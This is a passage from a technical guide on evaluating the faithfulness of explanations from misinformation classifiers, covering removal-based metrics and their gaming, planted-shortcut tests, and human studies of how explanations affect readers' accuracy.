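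Some differences between models remain after normalisation and are hard to interpret. On longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model doesn't fit the explanation methods' assumptions, such as independence between words, but they haven't tested this.

### Separate the verdicts and give a margin of error

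An average over all claims can change even when the explanations don't. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) point out in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* that a label is less likely to flip if the model would give the same label to an empty input.

If a classifier answers "not misleading" when it has no facts, removing facts pushes it towards that verdict. Its explanations might then have an average cumulative loss of 0.40 on posts it calls misleading and 0.02 on posts it already calls not misleading. The overall average is 0.21 if half the verdicts are "misleading" and 0.32 if four-fifths are. Reporting the average for each verdict separately removes this dependence on the mix of verdicts. It doesn't show whether the 0.02 comes from a bad ranking or from the default answer, although the total drop for those posts gives some indication.

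Splitting the results also leaves fewer claims in each group, which makes a margin of error more important. The margin comes from subtracting the random-order score from the explanation's score for each claim, then calculating a confidence interval for the average difference. If the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.30 (invented numbers), the 95% interval for 100 claims runs from −0.01 to 0.11, so the ranking may be no better than chance. With 1,000 claims, it runs from 0.03 to 0.07. The same calculation can compare two explanation methods, using the difference between their scores on each claim.

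The interval accounts only for the random variation in which claims you tested. Another training run of the same classifier might give a different result. The interval will also be too narrow if hundreds of the posts depend on the same few facts about vaccines, since those posts aren't independent. In that case, you can group the posts by topic and resample whole topics.

### Explanations built to win the test

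The best possible order is itself an explanation, and it has the best possible score. Once your runs have found it, you could show it to users instead of the classifier's own ranking.

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) tried this on a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences. They used beam search to find the order of words with the largest gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over all the steps. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of the ordinary methods, and 0.218 for a random order. The search also had the best sufficiency and took slightly less time than LIME.

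For some measures, you can find the best-scoring explanation without a search. If the score depends on whether removing the top word flips the label, you can remove each word separately and put the one with the largest effect first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar shortcut for infidelity, the gap between the changes an explanation predicts and the changes that occur. A standard least-squares formula produces the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity.

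These results may show a flaw in the metric. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A search might give a word a high score because of a quirk of the test, if the word has a large effect in one odd fragment of the sentence and almost none elsewhere.

Zhou and Shah favour the other reading, that the search yields a better explanation. If removal scores measure faithfulness, the order with the highest score is the most faithful, and there seems to be little reason to prefer LIME. They looked for signs of overfitting and found few. Flipping a label took the smallest share of words when they were removed in the searched order, 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. Removing only the top word flipped the label about equally often for both, at 25.0% and 25.5%. When Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, the searched order deteriorated a little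 faster than the others but stayed ahead on its target metric.

This support is weaker than it looks, because those other measures also work by removing words. Still, the two readings are compatible. The searched order accurately describes what happens when you delete words from a particular input, which can be useful to know. But its score on the same test isn't independent evidence, because the search used that test's results to choose the order.

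LIME and SHAP have some of this advantage. The search method that scored highest in Hase and colleagues' comparison on FEVER also had it, because it directly optimised the scores used to judge it. An attention ranking does not have it. A fair comparison should state which methods had access to reduced inputs and include a different kind of test.

Someone can also game the score by changing the classifier. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly inflated comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. This worked because inputs with missing pieces look different from complete ones, so a model can treat them differently.

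A crude version of this trick is to train the DNA classifier to output 0.50 whenever any fact is missing. Every ranking, including a random one, would then score 0.40, so comparing the score with the random-order baseline would reveal the trick. It would be harder to detect if the classifier's output changed only when the cited facts were missing.

### Measures that pick different winners

If the measures all captured faithfulness, they should mostly agree on which explanation is best. Chan and colleagues give an example where two measures disagree about four explanations of why a model classified the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. When the explanations were ranked by the share of words needed to flip the label, LIME's came first and the one from removing single words came last. The two swapped places when ranked by sufficiency.

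To find out which measures to trust, they paired an explanation from a real method with random scores for the same input, and counted how often each measure gave the real one the better score. They call this rate diagnosticity, and used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. For BERT, comprehensiveness was right in 76.7% of pairs on average, sufficiency in 73.6% and the share of words needed to flip the label in 67.6%. Checking whether the label flips after removing only the top word was right in 8.1%. Usually neither removal flips the label, so the pair is a tie, and the low figure doesn't mean that the measure favours random explanations.

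Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five runs per input. The recommendation is reasonable, but their test assumes that an explanation from a real method is almost always more faithful than a random one. That is doubtful for some methods, since attention and gradients came close to random rankings on FEVER. The test may therefore have marked some correct answers as wrong. One of their methods also scores words by removing them, which favours measures that remove words too.

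Later figures are less encouraging. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of only 0.394 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for the matching form of sufficiency. Versions that account for the size of each importance score did better, at 0.529 and 0.462. Which explanation methods came out best again depended on the measure.

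The disagreement grows when the test doesn't involve removal. LIME does very well in most of the removal tests described so far, but its correlation was only 0.04, against 0.72 for the best method, in Zaman and Belinkov's test, which checks whether a model's explanations of a sentence and its translation match. LIME builds each explanation from random samples, so some of the mismatch may be noise, but a removal test would be unlikely to reveal that weakness.

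Measures for written explanations have the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two yes-or-no faithfulness measures on explanations of answers to common-sense questions. The measures disagreed in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. The rate ranged from 36% for a Mistral model to 54% for the larger of two Llama models. In most of the conflicts, the first measure classified the explanation as faithful and the second didn't, so some of the disagreement may be because the second is stricter.

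Sun concludes that no single metric is enough for all tasks. If two measures agree that one explanation is better, the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of either. If they disagree, you should report both, since choosing the measure after seeing the results would let you pick the winner.

### Plant a cause and see whether the explanation finds it

You can escape this circle by building a classifier whose reasons you know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did so by planting shortcuts in training data. Adapted to the vaccine classifier, their method would work like this:

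1. Copy some training posts and assign their labels at random. Add the meaningless triple "zorb, next to, quill" to the copies labelled "misleading" and "zorb, far from, quill" to the others.
2. Train one classifier on the original data plus these copies, and another on the original data alone.
3. Test both on new posts prepared in the same way. If the first gets nearly everything right and the second gets about half, the first must be using the planted triples.
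4. Check whether the explanation puts the planted triple at the top, and whether the removal score rewards it for doing so.

The third step makes the cause known. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a shortcut scored at least 99.7% on the planted test sets, and those trained without it scored 50%.

They planted special tokens in film reviews and online comments. Sometimes one token determined the label. In a harder version, that token counted only if a second one was also present, and in a third version the label depended on the order of two tokens. Here is the share of planted tokens that four methods put at the top of their rankings for short film reviews:

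| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: second token needed | LSTM: order of two | BERT: one token | BERT: second token needed | BERT: order of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

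The best method for BERT is the worst for the LSTM whenever the shortcut involves two tokens. Small details also matter, since averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its overall size lowered BERT's results to between 0.34 and 0.46 across the datasets. All these figures come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

Ranking words by the size of their gradients works surprisingly well for finding a planted shortcut, given that the same method had the lowest comprehensiveness in Zhou and Shah's comparison, apart from random order. One possible reason is that a gradient's size doesn't show which label a word supports, so the ranking mixes supporting and opposing words. This mixing lowers removal scores, but a planted shortcut is so much stronger than the other words that it hardly matters.

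Zhou and Shah's own tests show that removal scores can miss planted words. They added sentences such as "This is a great movie!" to reviews with random labels. Their search put 92% of the planted words at the top when only the positive reviews received a sentence, but found only 67% when the negative reviews also received sentences of their own.

Removing a sentence from a positive review changes the verdict if the review looks negative without it. But removal can also leave the model with no cue for either label. A removal test of a misinformation classifier will likewise work best when the absence of evidence points towards the other verdict.

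Nobody can pass a planted test by searching for the highest score, because the explanation method isn't told what the tester planted. But the test covers only a specially trained copy of your classifier and the kinds of cause you thought of planting. A method's success with single tokens is weak evidence that it will handle harder cases. On long film reviews, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but only 35% of the tokens when the shortcut required two.

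*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies a related idea to written explanations. It edits a language model's knowledge so that testers can tell which of two explanations reflects how the model reached its answer, then checks whether each faithfulness measure scores that explanation higher.

### How faithful, and for which changes

Removal tests depend on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They identify two other assumptions behind faithfulness tests. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The other is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, which is the basis of Zaman and Belinkov's translation test. Jacovi and Goldberg set out all three so that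 people can debate them, without endorsing any.

The DNA post violates the linearity assumption, because removing its first two facts together causes a drop of 0.40, while removing them separately causes drops of 0.10 and 0.08. An explanation that scores the facts at 0.10 and 0.08 is accurate for each deletion alone, but its total of 0.18 is far too low for the pair.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that asking whether this makes the explanation unfaithful is the wrong way to frame the problem. Every explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so the two will differ on some inputs. If one counterexample is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method will fail, and the test won't help anyone choose between them.

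They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model, task or group of similar inputs but not for another. For example, the vaccine classifier's explanations could be reliable for claims about DNA but not for claims about death rates.

The obvious objection is that "faithful enough" lets developers set their own standard. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the field still needs formal criteria and leave them to future work. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one. An explanation is faithful with respect to a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance if it meets two conditions:

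- Its scores predict the effect of each change to within the tolerance.
- The model's training covered inputs changed in this way, so the test doesn't depend on how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the scores of 0.10 and 0.08 meet the first condition when you delete either fact alone. They fail it when you delete both, because the predicted drop of 0.18 is off by 0.22. You have to choose the changes and the tolerance yourself, but the definition requires you to state them, so other people can decide whether your standard is good enough for their purpose. The definition is also more demanding than a removal score, because a ranking without numerical scores doesn't predict the size of a drop.

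### What to report

- The result of the check that the classifier uses its knowledge, and the drop when you remove all of it.
- The exact formula, including the output you measured, the number of removals and whether the average includes the step before any removal.
- The scores for each removal method separately, and any pieces that you grouped.
- The number of pieces removed and their typical length, matched across the explanations you compare.
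- The raw score next to the random-order score. If you compare classifiers, add the best and worst possible scores and the normalised result.
- Separate results for each verdict, with the classifier's mistakes included.
- The number of claims, a confidence interval for the difference from random order, and the number of training runs.
- Which explanation methods used reduced inputs to build their rankings.
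- At least one test that doesn't rely on removal, such as a planted shortcut, even if its result disagrees with the removal score.
- The kinds of claims, changes and tolerance for which you consider the explanation faithful.

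## Compare removal scores with human judgement

To find out whether the cited facts persuade readers, or help them judge posts more accurately, you need people as well as a removal score. There are four common ways to involve them:

| Measure | What people do | What you record |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Mark the evidence they consider relevant | How well their marks match the cited pieces |
| Preference | Compare explanations from different systems | Which explanation they choose |
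| Facts needed | Read the cited facts one at a time | How many they read before they accept the verdict |
| Reader accuracy | Judge claims with or without an explanation | The share of claims they judge correctly |

An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Overlap with human-marked evidence

Benchmarks for text classifiers often report overlap alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *HateXplain* (2020) does this for hate speech. *ferret* (2022), a tool for comparing explanation methods, includes three measures of faithfulness and three of plausibility.

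Suppose annotators judge only facts 1, 2 and 3 relevant to the DNA post, and an explanation cites facts 1, 2 and 5 (the numbers for this post are still invented). Two facts appear in both lists and four appear in at least one, so the intersection over union is 2/4 = 0.50. The F1 score is 0.67, because two-thirds of the cited facts are relevant and the explanation cites two-thirds of the relevant facts.

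Both scores depend on how many pieces you count as cited, and a ranking has no natural cut-off. The *ferret* tool sets the cut-off at the average number of words in the dataset's human evidence, and leaves out words with a negative influence. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025), which is about classifying what a user wants, takes the top five words because the human explanations usually contain four or five.

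You can avoid choosing a cut-off by scoring the whole ranking. Each time you reach a relevant fact, going from the top down, you note what share of the facts so far are relevant. The score is the average of these shares. If the explanation ranks the facts from 1 to 5, the shares are 1, 1 and 1, which average 1.00. If it ranks them backwards, the relevant facts come third, fourth and fifth, so the shares are 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, which average 0.48. *HateXplain* uses a closely related score, the area under the precision-recall curve.

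Overlap and removal agree here, since the cumulative losses for the two orders were 0.43 and 0.17. But a classifier that did not use its facts could cite them in the same order, and its overlap would still be 1.00 even though every drop would be close to zero.

Wrong verdicts cause a different problem, because annotators normally mark evidence for the correct label. For instance, a careful annotator would not mark the false fact "vaccine, never causes, fever", although it produced the wrong verdict on the post about fever. Overlap should be low in such cases, so it makes sense to average it separately for right and wrong verdicts.

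### How many facts it takes to convince a reader

Kou and colleagues ran two crowd studies on HC-COVID, using 50 claims and five workers per claim. In the first, workers chose which explanation they preferred when each system showed its top one, three or five facts. In the second, the researchers counted how many facts workers read before the explanation convinced them. On CoAID, a dataset of COVID-19 claims, workers needed an average of 2.25 facts from HC-COVID, compared with 2.93 and 3.32 from the two baseline systems.

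The count resembles a sufficiency curve, with a reader in place of the classifier. To draw the classifier's curve, you keep only the top fact, then the top two, and so on, and record the verdict's probability. Here are both curves for the DNA post:

| Facts shown | Classifier's probability of "misleading" | Readers convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 80% |
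| 4 | 0.89 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 100% |

If *cₖ* is the share of readers who accept the verdict after *k* facts, the mean number of facts they read is:

$$\text{mean facts read} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1 - c_k)$$

In the table, everyone reads the first fact, 60% read a second, 35% a third, 20% a fourth and 10% a fifth. That adds up to an average of 2.25 facts per reader, the same as HC-COVID's average on CoAID. This average corresponds to the area above the readers' curve, much as averaged sufficiency corresponds to the area between the classifier's curve and its probability on the full input. Lower is better for both. Wang and colleagues did something similar with a small language model, counting how many reasoning steps were enough for a verdict.

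If the classifier were replaced with one that reacts only to capital letters and gives 0.90 in every row, the readers' column would stay the same, because readers respond to the facts on the screen. The 2.25 is therefore evidence that HC-COVID's facts are convincing, but it doesn't show whether the network used them.

Even as a measure of persuasion, the count has some limits:

- The baselines may have shown different facts in a different form, so HC-COVID's lead could come from better-written facts instead of a better order. Showing the same facts in random order would separate the two.
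- The average depends on how you count readers who are still unconvinced after the last fact. If you record them as having needed five, they look the same as readers whom the fifth fact convinced.
- A low count is desirable only when the verdict is right. An explanation that needs one fact to convince people of something false would get the best possible score.

### Readers can find explanations useful without judging better

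Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested reader accuracy with 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists. Each participant judged eight news items alone, then saw a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI system and judged them again. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with a written explanation. The researchers deliberately made two of the eight ratings wrong.

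With the system's help, crowd workers' accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.82 and journalists' from 0.88 to 0.89. These figures seem to combine all three groups, including the one that saw no explanations, so much of the increase may have come from the rating.

Schmitt and colleagues also report that crowd workers with written explanations performed about as well as journalists, with no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because only ten journalists saw that version. The difference wasn't significant in the group without explanations either, though it came close (p = 0.06).

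*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment. Both papers report 600 recruits and 167 exclusions, and several of their test statistics are identical, so they should count as one study. The later paper's conclusions about accuracy are less optimistic. It concludes that explanations made the system seem more useful and understandable but did not consistently improve performance, and could make people overconfident. Median accuracy was higher with written explanations, but results also varied more.

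Another of its findings matters more for faithfulness. In answers to open questions, 20.3% of participants without explanations asked for more information about how the AI reached its ratings, compared with 10.0% of those with highlights and 8.3% of those with written explanations. The study simulated an ideal system, and people had produced both the highlights and the text, so neither could have shown participants how an AI reached its rating. Yet both seem to have made participants less inclined to ask. Because the system was simulated, the study also had no real classifier to test for faithfulness.

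Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, found an even clearer gap between usefulness and accuracy. They had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, write two kinds of explanation for claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Content explanations discussed the wording of a claim, and social explanations discussed the speaker and the setting. Sometimes the two agreed on whether the claim was true, and sometimes they conflicted. In the first study, 213 people judged COVID-19 claims:

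| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Perceived usefulness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Content | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

People rated conflicting explanations as more useful than either kind alone, but they judged claims less accurately with them. Of the four conditions, the same one ranked first for both usefulness and accuracy, while the other three ranked in reverse order. Usefulness ratings alone would therefore favor the conflicting pair over a single explanation that helped people judge claims more accurately.

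The 85.1% should also be interpreted with some caution. While generating the explanations, Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts were right for only 43.67% of the claims whose explanations agreed with each other, and for 87.22% of those whose explanations conflicted. They then selected 24 claims and reviewed their explanations. Participants' high accuracy suggests that these explanations mostly pointed to the correct verdict. With an unselected set, agreement between the explanations might have misled people more often than it helped.

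The second study used 231 people and added political claims. Participants saw one explanation, judged the claim, and then judged it again after another explanation that agreed or conflicted with the first:

| Claims | No explanation | Explanations agree | Explanations conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 47.7% | 68.8% to 73.7% | 31.6% to 35.4% |
| Politics | 56.5% | 70.2% to 77.8% | 22.2% to 29.3% |

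The ranges cover both orders of presentation. Gong and colleagues conclude that conflicting explanations don't improve accuracy. The explanations actually appear to have lowered it, since people did much better with no explanation, but the researchers left the control group out of their statistical tests. One of the two explanations always supported the right answer, so an accuracy of 22.2% means that people mostly followed the wrong one.

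The study hid GPT-4o's overall verdict from participants to isolate the effect of the explanations. That is a good way to study readers, but it doesn't show whether the speaker's record or the wording determined GPT-4o's verdict. You could test this by removing one kind of information from the prompt and asking for the verdict again.

### Persuasion when the system is wrong

A study of persuasion should include claims that the system gets wrong. If it includes only false claims that the system correctly calls false, you can't distinguish readers who understood the explanation from readers who believed whatever the system said.

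Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, included both kinds of case. In their system, ED2D, two teams of language-model agents debate whether a claim is true, using evidence from Wikipedia, and other agents judge the debate. Readers see the verdict, the debate and the evidence. The researchers compared these with articles by professional fact-checkers at Snopes. They recruited 200 people, with 25 in each condition, and each person judged ten true and ten false claims:

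| Claims | No explanation | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

On false claims, a correct ED2D explanation raised people's accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 17.6. Wrong explanations also made people more willing to share false claims, raising the average rating from 3.09 to 3.55 on a seven-point scale. A correct Snopes article only partly made up for a wrong ED2D explanation. Accuracy was 13.2 points lower when people saw both than when they saw Snopes alone.

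ED2D correctly classified 203 of the 252 false claims in the researchers' dataset and 146 of the 196 true ones. If the effects in the table applied to all of these claims, the average gain would be about 10 points on false claims and about 6 on true ones. Someone who used ED2D regularly would therefore still benefit overall, but on the roughly one claim in five that it gets wrong, it would do about as much harm per claim as it does good on the others.

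The study doesn't show how much of this came from the explanations, because no group saw ED2D's verdict alone. Some readers may have accepted the verdict without following the debate.

Han and colleagues also gave people ten new claims without explanations. Those who had previously seen correct ED2D explanations scored 75.9%, against 66.9% for the control group, so they may have learned something they could apply elsewhere. But nobody who had seen the wrong explanations took this test, so we don't know whether people also apply bad reasoning to new claims.

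A removal test alone wouldn't separate the helpful explanations from the harmful ones, because an explanation of a wrong verdict can be faithful. Such an explanation could still help a reader notice the mistake, for example if it cites a Wikipedia passage that the judges misread.

### Do removal scores and human ratings go together?

None of these misinformation studies paired people's judgements with removal scores for the same explanations, so they don't show how well the two correlate. The nearest evidence comes from other text tasks and is limited.

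On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention matched the human-marked words better than LIME did but had lower comprehensiveness. Two methods are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation between these measures.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness of written explanations in two tasks. The correlation was stronger on ComVE, a common-sense task, than on e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. However, GPT-4o, rather than people, rated plausibility, and the paper measured faithfulness by activation patching rather than removal. Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another and measures how the output changes. The paper also urges caution because the sample was small.

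The comparison also seems to have been between models, with the stronger ones doing better on both measures. This doesn't show that the more convincing explanations from any one model are more faithful, as this invented example illustrates:

| Explanation | Plausibility rating | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, explanation A | 2 | 0.30 |
| Small model, explanation B | 3 | 0.20 |
| Large model, explanation A | 4 | 0.60 |
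| Large model, explanation B | 5 | 0.50 |

The large model has the higher average for both plausibility and faithfulness, so the correlation between models is positive. But for each model, the more plausible explanation is the less faithful one, so plausibility is a poor guide to which of a model's explanations to trust.

For a misinformation classifier, the correlation between removal scores and human judgements is useful when it is measured across different explanations of the same verdict. Comparing different claims can mislead, much as comparing models can, because some claims have clear, decisive evidence. That evidence could make their explanations both more convincing and more important to the classifier, whatever order the facts are in.

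You also need a fairly large sample. With 100 independent pairs of scores, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about 0.00 to 0.38. With 1,000 pairs, it runs from 0.14 to 0.26.

Some papers report a measure that sounds like human judgement but involves no people. Lourenço, Paes and Weyde (2025), in *Exploring Content and Social Connections of Fake News*, present a detector called mu2X and test the "trustworthiness" of its explanations as follows:

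1. Pick 30% of the input features at random and call them untrustworthy.
2. Remove them and rerun the classifier. If its prediction changes, label the prediction untrustworthy.
3. Have a simulated user, who sees only the explanation, estimate whether removing those features would change the prediction.
4. Compare the simulated user's answers with the labels from step 2.

This tests whether an explanation predicts the effect of a removal, so it belongs with the faithfulness measures. Nearly all the F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.82, but they are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often predictions stayed the same after the removal. If 70% did, a simulated user who trusted every prediction would score 0.82 without looking at an explanation. Lourenço and colleagues leave assessment by people to future work.

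### Two kinds of disagreement

When an explanation has a high removal score but people don't find it convincing, the classifier may have relied on a bad reason. One of mu2X's examples might be such a case. A post announced that a coronavirus vaccine was ready and could cure patients within three hours. The classifier correctly called it misinformation, and the explanation cited its 26 retweets and 42 replies. Lourenço and colleagues don't report whether removing those counts changes the verdict. If it does, the explanation is faithful, but a true post could easily have the same counts.

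They add their own interpretation, that users who retweet tend to spread misinformation. This makes the explanation more convincing, and they did find that people who had shared the post tended to have other posts classified as misinformation. But a retweet count doesn't show who retweeted. Adding a sensible interpretation to an odd explanation can hide that the classifier used an odd reason. It would be better to show the explanation as it is and try to fix the classifier.

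Conversely, people may find an explanation convincing even though the classifier did not use the cited facts. For example, the DNA classifier's verdict barely changed when unrelated facts replaced its own. Once you have ruled out duplicate facts and near-certainty as causes of the low score, the facts may still be true and worth showing, but they should appear under a heading like "related facts" because "why we flagged this post" would be false.

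A removal score and a human usefulness rating can disagree without either being wrong. A reader who already knows that the cell nucleus contains DNA gains nothing from the triple "cell nucleus, contains, DNA", but the classifier may need it to connect the other facts. The triple would then have a high removal score and a low usefulness rating.

### Report both scores without merging them

Combining the removal score and the human rating into one measure of quality can hide different problems. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. A faithful explanation that nobody finds convincing might have a removal score of 0.90 and a human rating of 0.10, while a convincing one that cites knowledge the classifier didn't use might have 0.10 and 0.90. Both average 0.50, but the first reveals a problem with the classifier and the second misinforms readers about how it works.

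To keep the scores separate and comparable:

1. Choose the claims before computing either score, and include enough wrong verdicts to analyse them separately.
2. Show people exactly the pieces that you remove from the classifier's input, in the same order. If you rewrite the triples as fluent sentences for readers, you are testing a different explanation.
3. Compute the removal scores and subtract the random-order baseline.
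4. Divide the readers into groups. Give one group only the claim, another the claim and the verdict, and the others the claim, the verdict and one kind of explanation. Include a group that sees the same number of randomly chosen facts.
5. Ask readers to judge whether the claim is true before you ask how useful or convincing they found the explanation.
6. Report reader accuracy and ratings separately, and split both by whether the verdict was right.
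7. Give the correlation between removal scores and human ratings with its margin of error. Also count how many explanations score high on both, low on both, or high on only one, using cut-offs that you chose in advance.

The results might look like this for two rankings, if readers see the top three facts from each (invented numbers, with the random-facts group left out for brevity):

| What readers see | Removal score above random order | Reader accuracy, right verdicts | Reader accuracy, wrong verdicts |
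|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | – | 65% | 62% |
| Claim and verdict | – | 76% | 50% |
| Claim, verdict and attention's top facts | 0.01 | 86% | 38% |
| Claim, verdict and LIME's top facts | 0.14 | 82% | 55% |

You need to test wrong verdicts as well as right ones, because attention looks better than LIME on right verdicts but misleads readers more on wrong ones. Attention's removal score is also barely above chance. In this example, LIME's facts lead to more correct judgements overall once the classifier is wrong more than about 19% of the time. For comparison, ED2D was wrong on 22% of the claims in Han and colleagues' dataset. A more faithful explanation won't always make errors easier to spot, so you have to measure its effect on readers as well.
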